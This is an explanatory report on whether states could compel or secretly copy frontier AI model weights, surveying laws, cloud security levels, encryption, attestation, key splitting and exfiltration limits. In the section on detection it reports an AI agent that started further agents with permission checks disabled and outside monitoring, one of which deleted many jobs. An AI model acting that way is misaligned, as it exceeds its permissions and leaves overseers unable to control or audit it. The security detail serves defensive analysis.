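The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. It may do so to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the documents supplied are not enough, or to investigate serious risks at EU level. Under Article 92, it can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can fine a developer for refusing access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

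Source code is the program that trains or runs a model, and it does not contain the weights. "Further appropriate technical means" might include letting an inspector examine the weights on the developer's machines. An annex to the Act explicitly lets the body that certifies some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, see a trained model's "relevant parameters" when other methods have failed. Article 92 does not mention weights, although the legislators had wording for them in the annex.

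Even broad access for evaluation would not entitle officials to keep a copy of the model and use it for their own work. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, protect trade secrets and answer to the EU's courts. It can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the market, but neither power gives the Commission a copy. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would be a poor basis for obtaining a model for military use.

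The EU's closest equivalent to a rated order is in the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which has applied since May 2026. After the member states' governments activate its emergency mode, the Commission can ask companies to prioritise orders for scarce goods or services. A company may decline, but if it accepts, the order takes precedence over its other contracts. The Act excludes defence products. The Commission might one day use it to get a hospital system access to a model before other customers, but could not use it to obtain the weights.

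### France and Mistral

National security remains the responsibility of each EU member state, and France has one of the broader requisition laws. A 2023 reform allows the Council of Ministers, which the president chairs, to requisition "all goods and services" needed to meet a current or foreseeable threat to the population, the country's territory or institutions, or activities essential to national life. The law also covers France's defence commitments to its allies. In urgent cases, the prime minister can act alone to protect the interests of national defence.

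French law would probably treat weights as goods. The country's highest criminal court held in 2015 that a blogger who had copied files from a public agency's server was guilty of stealing them, although the agency still had the originals. A government lawyer could cite that case to show that a digital file can be taken. Mistral would reply that the state may requisition only what is necessary, and that an order to run its model for the army would be enough.

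Mistral could ask the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, for an urgent ruling. The judge is supposed to decide within 48 hours when a fundamental freedom, such as the right to property, is at stake, which is faster than in many countries. The request does not automatically suspend the government's order, and refusing to obey the order is a crime. The state would owe Mistral compensation for direct losses.

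France may never need to requisition a Mistral model. Mistral Large 4 is open-weight, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives it access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The same 2023 reform lets the government order companies with defence contracts to put its work first. A requisition would make sense mainly if Mistral had kept a model private, or if the company came under foreign ownership and wanted to end the agreement.

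France also has a secret route to the weights. Its intelligence services may enter a computer system and copy its data for listed purposes, including the country's "major" economic, industrial and scientific interests. The prime minister authorises this after consulting an independent commission. If he overrides its objection, the Conseil d'État must rule within 24 hours, and the copying normally has to wait for that ruling. The law is meant for gathering intelligence, so using it to acquire a French company's product would be hard to justify.

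| Law | Could it yield a copy? | In secret? | Who approves? | Can the company appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: mobilisation law | Probably, at least by taking servers | Not from the holder, who may be a cloud provider | Legislature's Standing Committee, or cabinet and military commission if urgent; then local officials | In theory, with poor prospects |
| China: intelligence and data laws | Probably, for intelligence, security or crime | Yes | The agencies | With poor prospects |
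| Britain: emergency regulations | Yes, if the emergency requires it | Hardly | Ministers, then Parliament within seven days | Yes |
| Britain: equipment interference | Yes, if necessary and proportionate | Yes | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Yes, if it suspects anything |
| EU: AI Act | Access for evaluation only | Not from the developer | The Commission | Yes |
| France: requisition | Probably | Not normally | Council of Ministers, or prime minister if urgent | Yes, urgently |

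### When the developer is foreign

A state can enforce its orders on machines in its territory, no matter who owns the files on them. American developers that sell through Amazon's Bedrock in Paris or London probably have copies of their weights there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they have little reason to store weights there. Kwiatkowski finds no exemption for foreign companies in China's mobilisation law, so any that did store weights there would get no special treatment.

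Suppose France requisitions an American model from a data centre near Paris. The order goes to the cloud provider's French subsidiary, whose managers can be prosecuted in France. The US government then tells the parent company that handing over the weights would be an illegal export. The cloud provider must break one country's law or the other's, and neither country's courts can release it from both. If the decryption keys were kept in California, the French subsidiary could hand over only an encrypted file. The developer might want to delete the copy first, but doing so after receiving the order could be a crime.

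The same conflict arises in reverse when the US government uses the CLOUD Act to demand data stored in Europe. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data stored in the EU where that would conflict with European law. Weights are mostly non-personal data, although a model may have memorised some personal details. A provider may comply with a foreign order if an international agreement covers it, or if the order meets conditions such as being specific and open to court review. A secret order for a whole model would be unlikely to meet these conditions. China's Data Security Law is stricter and forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official permission.

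Retaliation may restrain governments more than these rules do. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law for the first time to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It feared that the company's owner was moving technology and production to China. Days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's factories there, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November. A European government that took an American model could likewise lose access to the next one and to the cloud services that run much of its administration.

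## How easily could a state copy weights from the cloud, and could it use them?

A leading intelligence service could probably copy a frontier model's weights if it made this a priority. The developer's own government would find it easiest, because many of the people with access to a copy live under its laws or already work for it. A rich state has the servers and the small team of engineers needed to run the copy, but newer models would surpass the copy within months.

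### Who can reach a copy?

A developer that serves a model to the public loads its weights onto many machines at once. Five groups work close to those copies and answer to different employers and governments.

| Who | What they can reach | Who could press them to help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The file itself in a few jobs; in most others, only the running model | The developer's home government, or a foreign service that recruits an employee |
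| The cloud provider's administrators | The machines, storage and network; on a service like Bedrock, the running model too | The governments of the provider's home country and of the country where the data centre stands |
| Hardware and software suppliers | Rarely the weights, but their products run on the machines that hold them | The governments of the countries where they work |
| Data-centre personnel | The physical machines, usually without a login | The government of the country where the data centre stands |
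| Operators of classified networks | A complete copy, out of the developer's sight | The government they already work for |

Most of the developer's staff never need the weights file, because they can do their work by running the model. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

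Security in practice has sometimes been looser than either view suggests. Lisa Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works to protect AI developers from hostile states. She said in *Security* (2025) that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected developers to phase this out. She also mentioned a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents about the company's chip designs. Google has a strong reputation for security, so the case suggests that it is hard to stop an employee from taking files.

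A cloud provider's administrators control the machines and much of the software that the developer's programs run on, though they don't need to see the weights to do their jobs. Technicians and guards at the data centre may work for another company that owns the building. A developer can vet its own staff but has to trust these companies to vet theirs.

An agency that wanted to move the weights from a classified network would have to get around its own rules and perhaps a reluctant contractor, but not the developer.

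### Why encryption leaves the weights readable

Developers can encrypt the weights in storage and while sending them between data centres, so a file copied at either point is useless without the key.

To answer a question, however, a chip has to multiply by the unencrypted weights, because existing methods of computing with encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. The system therefore decrypts the weights when it loads the model and keeps them in the chips' memory while the model runs. For a commercial service, that means day and night in every data centre that serves the model.

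If the chip is not protected against tampering, whoever controls the machine may be able to read the weights during computation, even if the developer has encrypted every stored copy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the task force, therefore calls for tamper protection around the parts of a chip "where data exists unencrypted during computation".

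### RAND's five security levels

RAND listed 38 ways an attacker might gain access to a model's weights. It then defined five security levels according to which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations, which they can mount more than 100 times a year |
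| SL5 | The most capable states, on the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It thought off-the-shelf products and the industry's usual methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Experts disagreed most about the two highest levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others said that no system could seriously hinder the top states. RAND's levels are therefore a better guide to a company's effort than to the odds that a particular state would fail to steal the weights.

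The study mostly covered foreign states, but warned that companies would have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. A home government can combine spying with legal orders, security clearances and contracts, and it can approach a cloud provider's managers openly.

A developer that wants to reach SL5 may also need its government's help. RAND expected this, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without classified contracts or new legal powers. Such help makes sense against China but is poor protection against the US government, because the officials who help vet a developer's staff and inspect its buildings would learn who can reach the weights and how.

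### Where developers stand now

Developers have strengthened their security since 2024, but their published standards still don't cover attacks by the most capable states. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. Thiergart also thought that a few might have some SL4 measures and that others were well behind.

Anthropic states most clearly which attackers its standards exclude. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, which it described as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The standard also covers state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not those that devise a new attack for a particular target. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the standard, which previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"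 and now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). An administrator who copied the weights at a government's request would probably fall outside the standard.

The company's position had changed little by August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's own report, says that the protections still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. It listed ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on how fast data can leave the network, but removed the caveats on six of them from the public version. Outsiders cannot properly check the list, but Anthropic had little reason to invent the weakness it admitted.

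Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and AI is strengthening attackers faster than defenders are improving. As developers close off other ways to obtain a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy dealt with state theft more directly. Anthropic then expected to need protection against "state-level adversaries" if its models could greatly speed up AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes that policy as tying required security measures to levels of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy built around published safety goals and risk reports. In explaining the change, it quoted RAND's view that SL5 was not yet possible.

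Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's levels to recommend roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 only for a model that could fully automate AI research at Google. These recommendations don't show what security Google has, but even the highest is below SL5.

The task force hopes to make security at that level possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. They propose a network cut off from the outside world, on which a developer could train models and use them internally. They don't propose serving the public from it, and Thiergart had asked in her talk whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress,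 an American think tank, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Even if that effort succeeds, the models that companies sell through the cloud may remain easier to copy than those they use only internally.

### When a government copied data from its own companies

On 30 October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were secretly copying data as it travelled between the data centres of Google and Yahoo. According to an NSA document from that January, the agency had processed about 181 million new records from this source in the previous 30 days, including the contents of messages and details of who had sent them. The copying took place outside the United States, on links the companies treated as private and had not fully encrypted.

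At the time, the NSA could already demand data on foreign targets from Google and Yahoo under section 702 of FISA, but it also collected data from them covertly. The agency said that it pursued only valid foreign intelligence targets and did not collect data abroad to get round the limits in American law. Both companies said they had not given it access to their data centres. Google had already begun to encrypt the links between its data centres and sped up the work. Yahoo announced that it would encrypt its links too.

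The NSA wanted foreigners' messages and had no apparent interest in the companies' own products. Encryption between data centres would also make the same copying far less useful today. So the episode is weak evidence that the NSA would copy an American company's model, or that it could do so by similar means. But two of the world's most capable technology companies apparently learned from a newspaper how much the NSA was taking. That is much better evidence that a home government may copy its companies' data in bulk without telling them, even when it has a legal way to ask for it.

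### Copying a model and imitating it

News reports about "copied" models often describe distillation rather than the theft of weights. In distillation, a company sends many questions to a model through its API and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting model has different weights and may do well on the kinds of tasks in the questions but worse on others. The original developer still controls who runs the original model, so distillation is not seizure, although it may break the terms of service.

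Distillation is also easier to detect than covert copying, because every question passes through the developer's systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) said that another Anthropic report in September again named DeepSeek and Moonshot among the laboratories accused of copying its models. Neither accusation included obtaining Claude's weights.

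*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a defence that summarises or paraphrases some of the reasoning the model shows, so that an imitator learns less from it. When Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts, they gained clearly less at coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company called its defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate efforts to get round them.

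Gaining unauthorised use of a model does not give someone its weights. In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks, but they did not get the weights. Someone might try to reconstruct weights from a model's answers, but the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was highly uncertain.

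The American government has little need for distillation while it can buy access to most leading models. It might consider distillation if a developer refused to serve it, but it would then have to train its own model.

### Would anyone find out?

There is no confirmed public case of a state covertly copying a closed frontier model's weights, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also noted that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

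If one successful operation in ten became public within a few years, and states had copied weights three times, there would be about a 73 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that the public had heard of none of them. Nobody knows the rate of disclosure, but it would have to be quite high for the lack of known cases to be reassuring.

A developer's records may also have gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Monitoring did not cover these agents, so staff learned of them only from the damage. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

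Those machines may not have held weights, and Anthropic monitors access to weights separately. Still, the incident shows that a leading developer could miss serious activity on its own machines in 2026. Someone who wanted to copy a file quietly would avoid deleting anything.

Using the copied weights would not necessarily reveal that a state had them, either. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk someone recognising its answers, but an intelligence agency could run one on a closed network for years. The developer's best chance of finding out might be a leak from inside the government, like Edward Snowden's in 2013.

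### What it takes to run a copy

The government would first need chips with enough memory. A server with eight recent Nvidia chips of about 180 gigabytes each has 1.44 terabytes of fast memory. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would take up 1.05 terabytes and leave almost 400 gigabytes for conversations in progress. A closed model several times larger would need a few of these servers linked.

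How many servers the state would need after that depends on what it wanted to do. Suppose one server produces 2,000 tokens a second in total, or about 173 million a day. If each intelligence analyst uses 100,000 tokens a day, the server could support about 1,700 of them. AI agents that work for hours on their own use much more. If each agent used 10 million tokens a day, the same server could run only 17. A small group of analysts could therefore benefit from a copy almost immediately, but a government that wanted thousands of agents searching software for flaws would need a large data centre.

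The state would also need software that can run the model. Free programs such as vLLM can run many published models, but engineers might have to adapt them to a closed model with an unusual architecture. This would probably take a skilled team weeks rather than years, because the layout of the weights reveals much of the architecture. A state that also obtained the developer's own serving software, which Amazon holds for Bedrock, could skip most of this work.

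A copy may be more capable than the product the public uses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. The difference is that Fable 5 has more classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, but anyone who copied the public Fable 5's weights would have the same model and could run it without the classifiers.

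Chinese companies already train and run very large models, so China has plenty of people who could set up a copied model. American export controls have restricted China's supply of the best chips, which would limit how widely it could use the copy. A smaller state might have neither the people nor the machines, although it could rent ordinary servers abroad if it was willing to risk exposure.

#### What classified data centres change

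A government that already runs a developer's model on a classified network has solved most of these problems. At Los Alamos, OpenAI's o3 came with working software, suitable chips and staff with security clearances. If OpenAI withdrew its consent, the laboratory could keep the model running with what it already has, though OpenAI could stop fixing faults and sending new versions.

Classified sites would also help a government use weights it had copied elsewhere. Few people can see what runs there, and those who can are legally bound to keep it secret. But these sites have much less computing power than the commercial cloud, and the government also needs that power for other work. If a secret copy took up too many machines, other agencies would ask questions.

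### How fast does a copy age?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. In 2026 it reported that models stay at the top of this index for a median of about seven weeks. A government that copied the best model on the day it came out and took three weeks to get it running would typically have about four weeks before a newer model overtook the copied one.

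Even when new, the copy might not be the best model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a more capable model it did not plan to release. Epoch's figure depends mainly on models that outsiders can test, so a government that copied the weights behind a public service might be further behind than that figure suggests.

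However, a copied model that can translate intercepted messages or find flaws in old software can still do so a year later, even if newer models are better. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier developer, calls a model obtained by compulsion a "depreciating asset". jhallard expects it to fall behind other closed models within a quarter and perhaps, within a year, behind what skilled hobbyists can run. But jhallard also accepts that many military uses need reliability more than the newest model, though a small lead may matter a lot in cyberwarfare.

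The short lead also means that a government refused by one developer can usually wait a few months for a better model from another. Copying makes more sense if all the leading developers refuse the same use, or if one has a model far ahead of the rest and won't sell it. Such a model would be harder to reach, because a developer that isn't serving it to customers can keep it on fewer machines.

An agency that kept its access could also copy each new version as it appeared, so its copy would stay as current as the developer's own model. Continued access would therefore be much more valuable than a single copy of the weights.

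### Is staff cooperation the real constraint?

jhallard argues that a government can force a company to obey but cannot force its researchers to do their best work. They can easily find other jobs, and many are already rich. In the essay's imagined scenario, the government makes a developer remove a model's refusals. Staff deliver the new version, but it takes them twice as long as usual. Then a few senior people leave, investors grow nervous, customers drift away, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

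The essay's best evidence is Meta, which had hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had not rejoined the leaders when the essay appeared. If hiring willing researchers was not enough for a rich company to reach the frontier, a government relying on unwilling ones would struggle too. But some know-how leaks without anyone changing jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal certain methods.

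The rest of the scenario is speculation, and the events of 2026 have not followed it closely. The government publicly threatened and punished Anthropic, yet neither investors nor the public abandoned the company. But Anthropic never had to retrain a model under orders, so the dispute didn't show how its researchers would have reacted.

The argument is much weaker for covert copying, because employees who don't know about it have no reason to resign or slow down. They would go on building better models, which the government could copy in turn. Competent engineers could also run a copy or remove its refusals without the few people who know how to train the next frontier model. The need for staff cooperation makes it harder to take over a developer and keep it at the frontier, but it does little to stop a government from using a model that already exists.

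#### Could AI replace the staff?

Developers are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard admits that this could undermine the essay's argument. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research would be easier, because governments know how to pressure executives. jhallard also says that automation might not replace the last 50 or so researchers, who would then keep their bargaining power.

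The evidence on how close developers are to automating AI research is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated research, which it had earlier described as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it said this was becoming harder to rule out. By August, according to Axios, the company was less sure of its assessment of the unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Thiergart and colleagues expect automated research to become the main reason a state would want a model, and cite OpenAI's forecast that it will have automated researchers by 2028.

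A model that could do such research might help a government improve its copy without the developer's staff. The government would still need research software, data and far more computing power than it takes to answer questions. It would also need people who could tell a promising result from a misleading one, at least until AI could do that too. At present, a copy starts to go out of date as soon as it is made. If models become able to do most of the work of improving themselves, the weights will be more valuable to a government, and the staff's refusal to help will matter much less.

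## Which technical measures would prevent copying or make it visible?

A developer can make its weights much harder to copy in secret and set up its systems so that most copying leaves a record. Each measure requires the developer to trust somebody, such as a chip maker or the person who controls the keys, and most offer much less protection once an adversary controls the building. None gives the developer a right to refuse a lawful order.

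### Encryption and the keys

A developer that encrypts its weights can concentrate on guarding a short key instead of several terabytes of data. It can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device designed to use the key without releasing it. Large files usually involve two keys. One encrypts the weights, and the other stays in the device and encrypts the first. To load the model, a server sends the device a request to decrypt the first key, and the device does so only if its rules allow that server to have it.

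Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer, compares three places for the service that manages the keys:

- Renting it from the cloud provider that hosts the model is the most convenient. But the provider could then technically decrypt the weights, and so could anyone who took over the developer's administrator account and rewrote the rules.
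- Running it on the developer's own machines keeps the cloud provider out, but it takes difficult engineering and a secure connection between the two sites.
- Running it inside the protected hardware that runs the model means the key never leaves that hardware. The paper says RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this.

In the first two arrangements, the developer has to trust whoever can change the rules for releasing keys, even if that person never sees a key. Encryption also doesn't protect readable copies left over from training, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying them once the encrypted version is ready.

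### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing tries to protect the weights while a chip is using them, by running the model in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The key service releases the key only after attestation, a check on which software is running there:

1. The server starts a program in protected memory.
2. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it. This signed statement is the attestation.
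3. The program sends the attestation to the key service.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this program can read.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts answering questions.

If an administrator substituted a program that copied the weights out, its fingerprint would not match and it would get no key.

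The protection has to cover the specialised AI chips as well as the main processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the protection on Nvidia's chips slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7 per cent and a 70-billion-parameter model hardly at all. These figures may not apply to frontier models, which are much larger and run across many linked chips.

The developer still has to trust the chip maker, which vouches for the attestation by signing it. It also has to trust the people who wrote the approved program, because a flaw in it could leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer and the cloud provider both inspect the source code, compile it separately and compare the results. Another company may check the attestations, as Intel does for the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Intel,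 AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a developer worried about the US government would be relying on companies that government can pressure.

Commercial use is limited. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer this kind of protected inference through their APIs, although Google and Amazon sell some of the underlying technology. This finding covers what the companies document and sell, so they may use more of the technology internally. The paper judged that they could comply within two or three years if a regulator required protected inference. Several smaller providers sell confidential inference, but the term can mean protecting customers' prompts, the weights or both. Cohere, for example, promises that its encrypted service keeps prompts and answers private, which does not by itself protect a model from its host.

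NVIDIA has proposed a design that lets a developer keep exclusive control of its weights even on a customer's premises. On a classified network, this could let the Pentagon run Claude without being able to read the weights. If Anthropic also ran the key service, it could refuse to release the key when a server restarted, which would amount to a kill switch. The Pentagon would almost certainly object, since it already feared that Claude might fail to engage.

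### Approval by several people

By May 2025, an employee who needed access to Anthropic's weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically. A draft standard for the highest security level, by Thiergart and colleagues, would require one of the approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted staff, and two of those staff to be present in any room with protected machines.

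The developer has to trust the approvers not to collude and its administrators not to bypass the approval system. The cloud provider's staff may be able to reach the weights without using that system. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked Anthropic whether Google, Microsoft or Amazon could extract its weights if their executives wanted to. Anthropic staff replied that the company applied the same protections in the cloud as elsewhere, but that this threat was outside its security standard at the time. They doubted that executives would approve such a theft. Their doubt seems right for commercial espionage, but executives might well cooperate with a government order.

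### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a developer can limit how quickly data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits in 2025 and hopes to make them strict enough that an intruder would struggle to remove a model before anyone noticed. Thiergart and colleagues propose enforcing the limit in hardware, so that it would hold even if other defences failed.

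If outgoing data were limited to 10 kilobytes a second, sending out a 1.05-terabyte file, the size of Mistral Large 4, would take more than three years. But the limit has to leave room for the model's answers. A server producing 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 8 kilobytes a second. A service with 1,000 such servers needs 8 megabytes a second, which is enough to send out the whole file in about a day and a half. The developer could limit each server separately, but that would help little against someone who controlled all of them.

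Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that data limits work only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. The limits therefore suit a model used inside a company much better than a popular public service. The developer also has to trust whoever runs the network equipment, often the cloud provider, and a network limit cannot stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

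### Tamper-evident logs

An administrator can often edit an ordinary log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. If the developer regularly sends the latest fingerprint to outsiders, they can detect whether anyone has rewritten the log.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a system for safety tests that keeps attestations in transparency logs, so that others can later check which model and test a protected machine ran. A key service could similarly log every release of a key. If it had released the key 1,001 times to start 1,000 servers, an auditor could ask about the extra release. A gag order might prevent the company from explaining the extra release, but the auditor would still know that it had happened.

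A log of requests to the key service helps only if the developer can trust the system that writes it and somebody reads the entries. It would also miss someone who read the weights directly from a machine's memory, because that doesn't require a request.

### When the adversary controls the building

People with physical access have repeatedly broken hardware protections of this kind. In 2025, academic researchers broke them on current server processors from Intel and AMD, and showed that an attacker could then forge attestations. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the company's design does not protect against physical attack or a compromised administrator of the key service. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets, but warn that such features take years to develop.

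Until such chips exist, physical protection depends mainly on the building and its guards. The draft standard borrows from American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, including sealed walls, interlocking doors, shielding against stray signals and alarms that guards must answer within 5 or 15 minutes. These measures would delay a burglar or a foreign spy long enough for help to arrive. But if officials had lawfully taken over the site, the guards would probably let them in, and they could spend weeks examining the machines. With a forged attestation, they might then get the key service to release keys to a machine that was no longer protected. A developer that learned of the takeover should stop sending keys to that site, if the law still allowed it, but this would not protect weights already in memory.

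RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about purpose-built sites than RAND's 2024 study was. It proposes strict separation between systems, fixed software and one-way data links, and says such sites could be built "today with proven technologies". The report still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet shown that such a site works at full scale. It suggests using these sites for national security and emergency response. The government might well operate them, and they could protect the weights from China much better than from the officials running them.

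Official guidance is also unfinished. The *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) from NIST, the American standards agency, was still a draft for public comment in July.

### A key split among five holders

A company can divide a key so that no single person has it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a point on a curve and each holder gets a different point.

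Suppose the key is 7. The company chooses two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and uses them to write the formula 7 + 2*x* + *x*². It gives each of five holders the result for a different value of *x* from 1 to 5. These results are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of these points determine the curve, and setting *x* to zero gives the key. For the first three holders, the calculation is 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key.

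Five people cannot approve every server restart, so a practical system would give approved programs the weights' key automatically. A separate key, split among the five, would authorise changes to the list of approved programs. Three of them would have to agree before anyone could add a program that exported the weights.

Who must cooperate depends on where the holders work. In both arrangements below, the cloud provider holds no share.

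| Threat | Three holders at the developer, two outside | Two at the developer, three outside |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue employee with one share | Two others, who may both be colleagues | Two others, at least one of them an outsider |
| Cloud provider | Three holders, including at least one at the developer | Three holders, possibly all outsiders |
| Secret order | At least one person at the developer, who may be under a gag order | Possibly only the three outsiders |
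| Open order to the company | The developer's own three holders are enough | The developer's two holders and at least one outsider |

If any three of five key holders can unlock the weights, a developer with three of the holders can't be bypassed, but it can hand over the weights alone. A developer with only two can't do that, but officials could get the weights through the other three holders without its involvement. Requiring the three to include at least one holder from the developer and one from outside would fix both problems. A cloud provider with physical control of the running machines might still be able to read the weights without any holder's approval.

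The arrangement works best when the holders decide independently. If each of the five had an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least three would accept would be just under 1 per cent. A valid court order against all five removes that independence because it gives them all the same strong reason to comply.

#### Holders in two countries

If the five holders are split between the United States and Switzerland, one country always has at least three, which is enough for approval. If that country is the United States, American orders to those holders are enough. If it is Switzerland, the American government needs help from at least one holder there, but the Swiss government could obtain approval without any American holder. The Swiss government would still need access to the weights, at least in encrypted form.

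Requiring four holders instead of three would prevent either country from acting alone, but any two holders could then block a legitimate change by refusing or disappearing. Another option is to keep the threshold at three but put two holders in each country and the fifth in a third country.

An American court might also order the developer to instruct its foreign holders to cooperate. If they had to follow the developer's instructions, living abroad would offer little protection. They would need a real right to refuse, so the developer would have to give up some control over its product.

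### Could a company make itself unable to comply?

All these measures depend on people who can approve access, and a court can order those people to approve it, much as a court ordered Lavabit's owner to hand over his keys. The measures are much more useful against covert copying than against a compelled handover. Even in a compelled handover, though, they may force officials to involve more people, which would make it harder to keep secret.

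*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, claims that no subpoena can compel a provider to produce customers' questions that its system hides from it. That is plausible for data the provider never had in readable form. A developer differs because it created the weights and needs to update the software that runs them. A court could order it to approve an update that exports the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for dangerous models, a developer might keep the weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even it could not read them directly. The developer could still comply with a court order unless it also gave up the power to approve such an update.

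Building such a system before any order arrives is probably legal in the United States, since no general statute requires a developer to keep its weights ready for handover. In *United States v. Bryan* (1950), the Supreme Court said that inability to comply is ordinarily a complete defence to contempt of court. But it made an exception for people who are responsible for no longer having the documents, and the government would argue that the exception covers the developer. A system installed years earlier to keep out foreign spies would look much better to a judge than one installed a week after a threat from the Pentagon. Other countries may be stricter, as Britain's technical capability notices show.

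Deleting weights after an order arrives is far riskier. In *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), the Supreme Court let the Senate punish a lawyer who had allowed clients to remove subpoenaed papers from his files. Destroying records to obstruct an investigation or another matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction is also a federal crime, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. It is unclear whether that law covers every order for weights, but an executive would be reckless to delete them on the assumption that it doesn't. The duty to preserve evidence can begin before an order, once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable.

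The legality of automatic erasure is harder to judge. Many chips are designed to erase their keys when someone opens them, which is an ordinary security feature and requires no action from the company after the order arrives. But if executives knew that officials were coming with a valid order and deliberately left the feature on, prosecutors could argue that the executives intended to destroy the weights.

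### The case for emergency access

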